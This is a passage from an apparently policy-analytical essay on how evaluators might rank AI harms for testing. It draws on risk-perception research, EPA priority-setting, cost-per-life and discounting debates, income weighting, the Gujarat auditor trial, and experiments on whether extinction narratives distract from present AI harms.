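The organisers concluded that people were especially worried about over-reliance and recommended new evaluations for it, but the evidence for this worry is mixed. The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and that over-reliance on something they did not understand was "a huge concern", so people could have voted for it because they agreed with either half. A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners finished among the bottom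 five.

OpenAI had agreed to consider the results, and replied that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. It published tests for emotional reliance in October 2025, more than two years later and after the Raine lawsuit, so the exercise probably had little effect on the timing.

The organisers wrote 92 of the statements and removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This kept the exercise practical, but it also prevented participants from voting for stopping AI. However, participants wrote the five most popular statements, so the organisers' list did not determine the top of the ranking.

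Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a larger comparison in April 2025, based on surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and over 1,000 AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises the results as showing that experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy. The two groups had similar levels of concern about some harms. Pew found that 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions, and about two-thirds of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information. They differed more on job loss, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts.

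Pew's poll appeared while governments were giving discrimination a lower priority. In Britain, Peter Kyle had defended that change partly by saying it matched what the public expected. The poll covers only the United States, and respondents rated each worry separately without having to choose between them, but it does not support the idea that people regard bias as a minor issue.

The two groups of experts also seem to disagree with each other. Most of Pew's experts were not highly concerned about job loss, while the Delphi panel kept inequality and unemployment among its five most persistent risks. The questions differed, and Pew recruited from people who publish on AI in general, while Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel from people who work on its dangers.

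### Why experts and the public differ

The standard explanation comes from *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic's review of a decade of research. In the best-known experiment, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Unlike the other groups' rankings, the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity or technology caused in a year.

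Slovic and his colleagues then had people rate each activity on qualities such as whether its victims chose the risk. These qualities formed two clusters. *Dread* combined lack of control, lack of choice, fatal consequences and the potential for disaster. *Unfamiliarity* combined risks that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. The more dread an activity inspired, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts described the activities in much the same terms, but dread had little effect on how they ranked the risks.

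One reading of these results is that dread leads people into error, much as the availability heuristic does. On this reading, if a budget could prevent either ten dreaded deaths or twenty ordinary ones, it should go to preventing the twenty.

On the other reading, the public cares about something that expected harm leaves out. A person can reasonably mind a death that a company imposes on somebody more than one that a mountaineer risks by choice. The League members' estimates give this reading some support. They thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but still ranked it as the riskiest. However, they also thought a bad year could bring a disaster far worse than most experts considered plausible, and they may have been wrong. Slovic concluded that public attitudes contain both wisdom and error.

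If dread does deserve extra weight, evaluators have to give that weight to every harm that has these qualities. A catastrophe caused by a runaway AI would have them, and discrimination has some of them too. A job applicant does not choose to be screened by a biased tool, cannot control it and usually cannot see it.

Slovic's pattern does not fit the AI surveys neatly. In 2023 the public ranked misuse and unreliable performance above the dangers of advanced AI, while in 2025 experts put the more dreaded and unfamiliar risks at the top. The two surveys differ in too many ways to establish that the pattern has reversed, but a reversal would not be surprising. Experts on AI catastrophes lack the annual death figures that guided experts on nuclear power, so dread may affect their judgement as much as anyone else's.

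### The Environmental Protection Agency's ranking

In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which its own staff compared the problems the agency might tackle. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis, reported in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that about 75 managers and specialists spent nine months ranking 31 problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to things like buildings and views, and did not try to combine the four rankings.

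No problem ranked high in all four lists or low in all four. Many rankings were very different from the agency's own priorities, which looked more like the results of national opinion polls.

| Problem | Staff's view of the risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
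| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Medium | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature, low for health | Low | Low |

This does not prove that the agency was wasting its money, because the staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could rank low because the EPA was already dealing with it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from factories and cities, but not of hazardous waste, where the risk seemed modest even though little had been done about it. The staff also had less data than they expected. They had good figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants and had to guess at hundreds more.

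The project's design also caused some of the gap between the staff and the public. To keep the project manageable, the staff ignored whether people chose a risk, whether it was familiar and whether it was fairly distributed. This excluded several qualities that, according to Slovic, people cared about.

Congress had written the EPA's duties into nine major laws, often with deadlines, so officials were not simply following the polls. One of these was the Superfund law, which public alarm over Love Canal had helped shape and which then directed the agency's spending. An EPA official who agreed with the staff rankings could not just move the budget from waste sites to radon.

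The agency's next head, William Reilly, asked its outside scientific advisers to review the rankings. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) set out the conclusions of the 39 experts who carried out the review. *Environmental Protection* (1991), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported the board's finding that funding was still closer to public opinion than to scientific assessments. The auditors recommended that the EPA work with Congress to move money towards the greater risks, and teach the public about relative risk.

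The agency did shift some money toward higher-risk problems, which received about 18% of its proposed budget for 1993 and about 30% the year after. More than thirty states and cities carried out similar rankings. The 1987 report left out costs by design, but Louisiana State University's law school notes that people later used it as a "cudgel" when they argued that the government should have to weigh the costs and benefits of every environmental rule.

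Critics also objected to the principle of budgeting by risk. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* describes it as an attempt to turn a political argument about spending into the language of science. The staff's four separate lists show why this is a fair worry. Scientists can estimate how much cancer radon causes, but they can't measure how many cancers matter as much as a lost wetland.

### Giving the public the numbers

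In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a ranking method that would use both expert knowledge and public values. Florig and colleagues (2001) set it out in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*. It has five steps:

1. Specialists divide the hazards into categories that people can compare.
2. They choose the qualities to describe, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible outcome, how well science understands the risk and how much control people have over it.
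3. They write a short summary of each hazard, with figures and their uncertainty in the same format.
4. Participants rank the hazards alone, then discuss them in small groups and rank them again.
5. The organisers report the rankings, the reasons and any disagreements that remain.

Participants first rank the hazards by overall judgement. They then say how much each quality matters to them, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from those weights. If the two rankings conflict, a participant can look for the reason. For example, someone who gave deaths most of the weight but ranked a rarely fatal hazard first has to decide which answer to change.

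The method helps to distinguish between the two interpretations of dread. Participants who rank a frightening hazard lower once they see how few people it harms were probably mistaken about the facts, while those who keep it at the top are more likely to be expressing a value.

The researchers tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety hazards at a fictional middle school. The two orders were reasonably consistent, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Agreement was weaker for a set of hazards that differed widely in their qualities. This is a concern for AI, whose harms range from defamation to engineered pandemics. The summaries would also be hard to write, because the entry for expected deaths from a tail risk might have to range from almost none to millions.

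### How the choice of panel sets the weights

Suppose 60% of security specialists and 10% of labour economists would name cyberattack among their top three concerns. In a panel of 150 security specialists and 50 labour economists, 47.5% would choose it. With 50 security specialists and 150 labour economists, only 22.5% would. The share falls by more than half even though nobody has changed their mind. An organiser or funder who wanted a particular harm at the top could therefore put it there by choosing whom to invite.

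People's occupations can also give them an interest in how a harm is rated. Loakman and Lin asked 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holder's consent. Among the practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Both groups were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold more widely. But training without consent makes practitioners' work easier, and a panel drawn only from them would probably treat it as a smaller harm than the public would.

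A government that uses an expert panel to choose what to test can check how much the choice of members affects the ranking by publishing the results for each professional group and recalculating the ranking with every group weighted equally. If the order stays the same, objections to the panel's mix of professions are much weaker.

It can also ask different people different questions. Specialists and forecasters are better placed to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is, and later events can sometimes prove their estimates wrong, but they have no special authority on whether a thousand unfair rejections are worse than one death. A representative sample of the public that has seen the specialists' estimates has a better claim to decide how to weigh these harms than 272 people who study AI risk.

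## Disputes over putting harms on one scale

Once specialists have estimated how likely each harm is and the public has said what matters most, somebody needs a common scale to combine the answers. American economists and lawyers have argued about such scales since the 1980s, mostly over pollution and workplace safety. Their arguments show which assumptions change a ranking.

### Three scales and the prices inside them

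American agencies mostly compare harms in dollars. They price deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the 2025 value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

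Health planners more often count healthy years of life. The *disability-adjusted life year* combines the years people lose by dying early with the years they live with a disability. To use this scale, planners must judge how bad each disability is. When the budget can't cover everything, they must also set a price per year, such as the threshold that NICE uses when it advises England's health service on treatments. DCP3, a reference work on health priorities, warns that cost per year should be only one consideration when dividing a budget.

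AI researchers tend to rate harms by severity levels such as "minor" or "catastrophic". A level that covers both deaths and financial losses implies an exchange rate between them, even though it seems to avoid pricing anything. In the Delphi survey of AI risks, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses mark the same level, which works out to $100,000 per death. The official American value is $14.2 million per death, 142 times as high. At that value, $100 billion in losses would be equivalent to about 7,000 deaths.

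The survey's lower levels imply different dollar values per death. "Substantial" harm goes up to 99 deaths or $100 million, about $1 million per death. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds within a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

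A worldwide scale should probably use a lower figure than the American one, since the value of a statistical life varies greatly between countries, largely because incomes do. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies a much higher price, roughly $100 million per victim, because it equates thousands of deaths or grave injuries with hundreds of billions of dollars. The Delphi scale would class a $100 billion wave of fraud as catastrophic but not a disaster that killed 3,000 people, while OpenAI's definition would include the disaster but not the fraud. Neither document presents these figures as prices.

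The choice between counting lives and counting years can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot fault leads to the deaths of 10 teenagers with 60 healthy years left each, and another to the deaths of 30 elderly patients with 10 years left each. The second fault is three times as bad by number of deaths, but the first is twice as bad by years lost (600 against 300). Unlawful discrimination scores close to zero on both scales unless it makes people ill.

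American agencies have tried to give some lives more weight than others and then retreated. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to check how results changed if a child's death was valued at $26 million, twice as much as an adult's. It withdrew this guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), explaining that the evidence came from only four surveys, that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday, and that the agency would appear to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted. Agencies have also avoided giving less weight to older people's deaths since 2003, when an EPA analysis with a "senior discount" caused an outcry.

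The commission added that it could still give priority to children without changing the number. This is a good principle for AI evaluators too. Those who want to protect children first can say so openly, so that readers can see the estimate of harm and the policy choice separately.

### The quarrel over American safety rules

John Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986) compared 44 American health and safety rules by their cost per life saved. Morrall worked at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews regulations. The costs ran from $100,000 for car steering columns that collapse in a crash to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde at work.

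The median cost per life saved was $500,000 for rules against accidents and $37.6 million for rules against cancer. Morrall calculated that $1 billion would save 2,000 lives if spent on safety and 27 if spent on preventing cancer. The gap arose mainly because safety laws required "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while several health laws required almost complete protection. In effect, Congress had given a death from cancer many times the weight of a death from an accident without stating a number.

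*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and others, extended the comparison to 587 measures, including medical treatments. They found that the median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a later study, Tengs and Graham estimated that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder".

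In 1998, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* compared Morrall's table to an urban legend. She objected that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect, often because an agency had decided that they cost too much, and she saw those decisions as evidence that the system worked. Morrall's figures support her objection. The eight rejected rules had a median cost of $289 million per life saved, compared with $2 million for the 26 final rules.

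Heinzerling's other main objection was to *discounting*, which means giving a benefit less weight the longer people have to wait for it. Morrall discounted by 10% a year. Because cancer can take decades to develop, this reduced the estimated benefit of a limit on workplace arsenic from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35, which implies a delay of around 37 years. At 3%, with the same delay, the estimate would have been about 3.9 lives a year.

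Morrall discounted lives as well as costs because, if only costs were discounted, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years would look better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 today. Heinzerling replied that the discount rate depends on how much one values lives saved in the future compared with lives saved today, which is a moral question.

The lawyer and economist John Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, took a middle position in 1999. He accepted that 10% might be too high but thought a rate of zero went too far. His account of the dispute shows how much each step mattered:

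| Method | Rules that cost too much, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Morrall's original figures | 22 |
| Heinzerling's corrections, apart from discounting | 11 |
| The same corrections with no discounting | 2 |

The finding that costs per life saved vary widely held up, though the most extreme figures did not. In Morrall's figures, the arsenic limit cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life saved as the steering columns. Without discounting, the gap would still be about thirtyfold. Morrall later rejected most of the specific criticisms as misrepresentations or mistakes, and again found wide differences among 76 rules that agencies had actually issued.

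The claim about 60,000 lives held up less well. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the calculation. Tengs and Graham had apparently treated at least 59 of these as partly in force, so their calculation reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that experts thought some of these measures might be in use anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would voluntarily pay such high costs.

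Less than 2% of the lives saved came from moving money within the EPA, and more than half came from medicine. The study was better evidence that Americans were missing out on cheap medical care than that environmental regulators were wasting their budgets.

Anyone who compares AI tests this way should therefore count only money that somebody actually spends, and should publish the discount rate. At 10% a year, a catastrophe 30 years away counts for about 6% of its full size, compared with about 41% at 3%. A person who wanted long-term risks to receive less testing could bring that about by choosing a high rate, without arguing that the risks were small.

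### When the smaller expected harm deserves the test

Even people who agree on a scale can rank two harms differently. In a hypothetical case, harm X is certain to cost $1 billion every year, while harm Y has a 0.5% chance each year of costing $100 billion, which is an expected cost of $500 million a year. People who compare expected costs would rank X higher, while people more concerned about the worst case could rank Y higher.

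| Assumption | X | Y | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y has a 0.5% chance | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | X |
| Y has a 2% chance | $1 billion | $2 billion | Y |
| Y has a 0.5% chance, and catastrophes count threefold | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Y |
| Y has a 0.5% chance, and testing averts 1% of X and 20% of Y | $10 million averted | $100 million averted | Y |

The second row differs from the first on a question of fact. Forecasters could narrow that disagreement, though perhaps not by much. The threefold weight is a value judgement. Someone might defend it on the grounds that a sudden loss of $100 billion could ruin people who would cope with the same loss spread over a century. They should state the multiplier, or readers may mistake a moral position for a higher estimate of the danger.

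In the last row, the estimated size of each harm is unchanged, but testing for Y is worth ten times as much as testing for X because it prevents a much larger share of the damage. If each test costs $20 million, testing for X loses $10 million and testing for Y gains $80 million. An official who ranks harms by size alone would still pay to test for X.

The dollar values implied by severity scales can reverse this result again. Suppose Y is a disaster that would kill 7,000 people, and X is still a financial loss. At the American value, Y would cost about $99 billion, which barely changes the table. At the $100,000 per death implied by the top Delphi level, Y would cost $700 million. Testing for Y would then avert an expected $700,000 a year, far less than the $10 million from testing for X.

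### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The case for testing for a harm can depend on a probability that may be impossible to measure. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how damaging the bad outcomes would be. Putting such outcomes on a scale gives a false impression of knowledge.

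That objection has less force when the decision is whether to run a particular test. Testing for Y averts more harm than testing for X whenever Y's annual probability is above 0.05%. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, experts can disagree by a factor of fifty and still choose the same test. Their disagreement affects the choice only if some estimates fall below 0.05%, to 0.001% for example.

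In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman described a harder problem in work on climate change. Some dangers have *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss. As long as the pattern continues, the total grows every time the analyst includes a larger disaster. If each tenfold increase in size instead made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the additions would shrink to $10 million, then $1 million, and the total would stay below $112 million.

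Weitzman argued that people have too little data to rule out a fat tail. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that losses become ever more painful as people approach complete ruin. Together they imply that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is.

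William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and people are willing to give up almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin. In practice, people accept small chances of disaster all the time, and governments spend modest sums watching for asteroids.

Nordhaus's objection seems decisive against using the unlimited version of the argument to set priorities among AI harms. An evaluator could give infinite weight to engineered pandemics, loss of control and nuclear war, but those weights would not help divide a budget among the three. Weitzman's warning about the cap still applies, however, because leaving out every outcome worse than a $100 billion loss could determine the ranking, even if those outcomes are very unlikely.

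The value of a statistical life doesn't solve this problem, because it measures what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Multiplying the official value of $14.2 million by eight billion people gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. On that basis, even a one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $114 billion a year. But people could not pay anything like $114 quadrillion, and the figure doesn't show what they would sacrifice to prevent extinction.

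### Whose dollar counts

A further dispute is over whether a dollar lost by a poor person should count for more than one lost by a rich person. OMB's Circular A-4 tells American agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of their rules. The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final version that November, according to Robinson, a Harvard researcher. The new version allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income:

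*weight = (median income ÷ income of the group affected)*<sup>1.4</sup>

If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar lost by a household earning $25,000 counts as about $4.70, and one lost by a household earning $200,000 counts as about 25 cents. The circular exempted deaths from these weights, so agencies could keep counting rich and poor people's lives equally.

Such weights could easily change which AI harm ranks first. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs 1,000 applicants $3,000 each, and a voice-cloning scam takes $10,000 each from 1,000 people. The applicants earn $25,000 a year and the scam victims earn $200,000. Without weights, the scam does $10 million of harm and the hiring tool $3 million. With the circular's weights, the scam counts as about $2.5 million and the hiring tool as about $14 million.

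The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weighting on the grounds that an extra dollar does more for someone with little money. Leaving the weights out is not neutral either, because a method based on what people will pay gives more influence to those who can afford to pay more.

Many economists opposed the change, including every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis. One objection is that cash is a cheaper way to help poor people. Under the circular's formula, an agency could justify spending up to about $116,000 to protect a $25,000 house owned by a family on $25,000 a year, although the family would be better off with $70,000 in cash. This argument is strong for flood defences but weaker for biased hiring tools, because the government cannot easily compensate applicants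 who don't know that a tool rejected them unfairly.

Another objection is that the weights reflected the values of one administration. In January 2025, its successor ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version (White House, 2025). The same order required agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says this effectively replaced the comparison of costs and benefits with a comparison of costs alone, a test that gives no weight to the harm a rule prevents.

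An evaluator could avoid depending on one government's values by publishing results with and without income weights. If a new government then changed the weights, readers could still see how the change affected the ranking.

### Harms left without a price

In January 2026 the EPA went further for two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of the deaths and illnesses its clean air rules prevent. The EPA said its earlier estimates were too uncertain.

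Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that valuing expected lives saved at zero was unprecedented. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) argues that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty. The agency could have published a range. When a rule's costs have a dollar value and the lives it saves have none, those lives count for nothing in the final sum, whatever officials intended. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it counted what tests cost developers but left out discrimination because that harm was hard to estimate.

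Putting a price on everything does not guarantee a fair result, because whoever does the calculation chooses the assumptions. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis of another EPA decision. The agency had projected net benefits from abolishing limits on vehicle emissions, but the analysis corrected its assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion. Outsiders could at least correct the calculation because it was published.

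People also disagree about which side these methods favour. Graham, who led White House reviews of regulation from 2001 to 2006, argued in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that comparing costs and benefits had helped protect valuable life-saving rules, especially under a pro-business administration. Some environmental lawyers have argued that in practice it almost always weakened environmental protection. Both could be right about particular rules, since putting a price on a harm strengthens protection against it when people would otherwise ignore it, but weakens protection when the law would otherwise require it at any cost.

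The most basic objection is that some harms should have no price. Many people think nobody may trade a fundamental right for money. If a hiring tool illegally rejects disabled applicants, the employer cannot justify it by pointing to the savings. Fry adds that ranking risks involves judgements about whose interests matter most, and can exclude people who are already marginalised.

The usual answer is that evaluators already weigh harms against each other when they allocate a limited budget. Suppose an evaluator has $1 million, enough for either a bias audit that would prevent 500 unlawful rejections or a security test that would prevent $3 million in fraud. Choosing the audit implies that each rejection matters at least as much as $6,000 in fraud losses, while choosing the security test implies that it matters no more than that. Evaluators who refuse to discuss this comparison still make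 it, and the rejected applicants then find it harder to object.

This answer is right about budgets, but it doesn't refute the whole objection. A law can forbid discrimination however profitable it is, because a ban doesn't require anyone to weigh one victim against another. Deciding how many hours to spend looking for violations is different, because each hour could be used for something else. The $6,000 figure reflects one choice under one budget, and an evaluator with twice the money could have run both tests, so the figure doesn't measure what the right is worth.

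One way to respect both points is to set a minimum amount of testing for every legally protected right, then allocate the rest of the budget according to how much harm each further test would prevent. Some of the money spent on the minimum could have prevented more harm elsewhere. A legislature that wants to protect a right can accept that loss, and the evaluator can publish how large it was.

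## Experiments on auditors and on public attention

A common scale for harms is of little use if evaluators misreport what they find. Documents and surveys can't easily show whether an auditor's pay affects the report, because companies that hire strict auditors may differ from the rest in many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning pay arrangements at random. The best experiment of this kind was on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

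### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors who cheated could lose their licence. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. But plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

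Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state regulator. Of 473 plants, 240 stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
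3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants in the old system and found that the auditors there had been hiding violations. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

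Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant complied with the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, where a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The result is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

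The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Honest auditing worked here because the regulator acted on the results. It saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

### What the Gujarat trial leaves open

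The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This evidence is weaker because the bonus started for everyone at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would keep rehiring a lenient one. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, so a government that introduced only the central pool could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

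AI companies also choose their outside evaluators, so a regulator could try something similar by assigning evaluators at random and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Random assignment might be difficult because few groups can test the most advanced models.

A more serious limitation for AI is that the regulator had fixed the list of pollutants before the trial began. Auditors could misreport sulphur dioxide, but they had no say in which pollutants counted. The trial therefore shows how to get honest results within a category, but not how to choose the categories. An honest auditor could still miss a poison that was not on the list, just as a bias audit done honestly in New York can miss age discrimination.

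The bonus formula also had implicit weights. It averaged an auditor's errors on six water measurements, did the same for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. Each air pollutant therefore counted for a sixth of the score and each water measurement for a twelfth. This gave auditors twice as much reason to be accurate about sulphur dioxide as about ammonia in wastewater, regardless of how dangerous each one was.

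Random assignment might also change which harms AI evaluators examine. Companies now influence this by choosing among specialist groups, but if a regulator assigned evaluators at random, that influence would pass to whoever decides which groups can join the pool. The Gujarat trial could not test this effect because its auditors all measured the same pollutants.

### Bias that people cannot correct

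An auditor judging which harms matter most can be biased without realising how much, whereas one who invents a reading knows it is false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this kind of bias.

In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. No real client or fee was involved. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. When the auditors worked out their own figures for the accounts, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

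The second experiment used 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers first reported to their clients. They then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

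Even in private, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but their own estimates of the effect accounted for only about $1 million of the gap.

How advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing from being biased, were biased. But the experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The private estimates still differed by $5.2 million, and getting to know the client made no significant difference.

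Moore and colleagues acknowledge that participants faced no punishment for fraud, and that the advisers may have repeated their public figures to seem consistent. The advisers also started out as advocates, whereas an auditor is supposed to be neutral throughout. The size of the gap therefore does not reliably indicate how biased a real evaluator would be.

Moore and colleagues conclude that removing people's allegiances may be the only way to remove the bias. The Gujarat trial gives more hope for checks and incentives, but they worked there because a second person could measure the same wastewater. Nobody can check in the same way whether discrimination deserves more testing than cyberattacks, so the laboratory results are more relevant to choosing which harms to test. The same bias could affect an evaluator who works for a campaign group or a government.

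Another study, by the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein and colleagues, came closer to testing how people judge rules. It found that physicians were biased about conflict-of-interest policies meant to regulate their own behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University reported that financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias. AI developers may likewise be poor judges of which tests they should have to pass, even when they are trying to be fair.

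These findings also help in judging proposed safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, as well as waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. The waiting periods are probably more useful against unconscious bias, because they give an allegiance time to weaken, while a register only discloses it.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

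Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a predicted one.

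Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits. The table compares people who read about catastrophes with the control group.

| Question about present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
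| How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| How great would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance tests correct for testing 69 hypotheses. Without this correction, one would expect three or four hypotheses to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Only the −0.42 result suggests that they also distracted people from present harms, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction is possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Across all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than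 existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several messages on 1,063 people to find which would get people involved in AI governance. Messages about jobs and children motivated people most, and messages about existential risk least. This suggests that talk of extinction influences the public less than the critics fear.

### Worry can grow when a budget cannot

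*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as showing that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That reading is fair if the claim is about public concern. But many critics worry at least as much about where money and staff go, which the experiments did not test.

Participants rated each risk separately, so they could become more worried about one without becoming less worried about another. An agency with a fixed budget can't spend more time on one risk without spending less on another. Suppose it has 1,000 hours for testing, and spends 600 on discrimination and 400 on catastrophic risks. Headlines then make voters more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about discrimination. If the agency adds 200 hours of testing for catastrophic risks, it has to cut the time for discrimination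 by a third unless the legislature pays for the extra hours. A survey of voters would find no distraction even if the agency made that cut.

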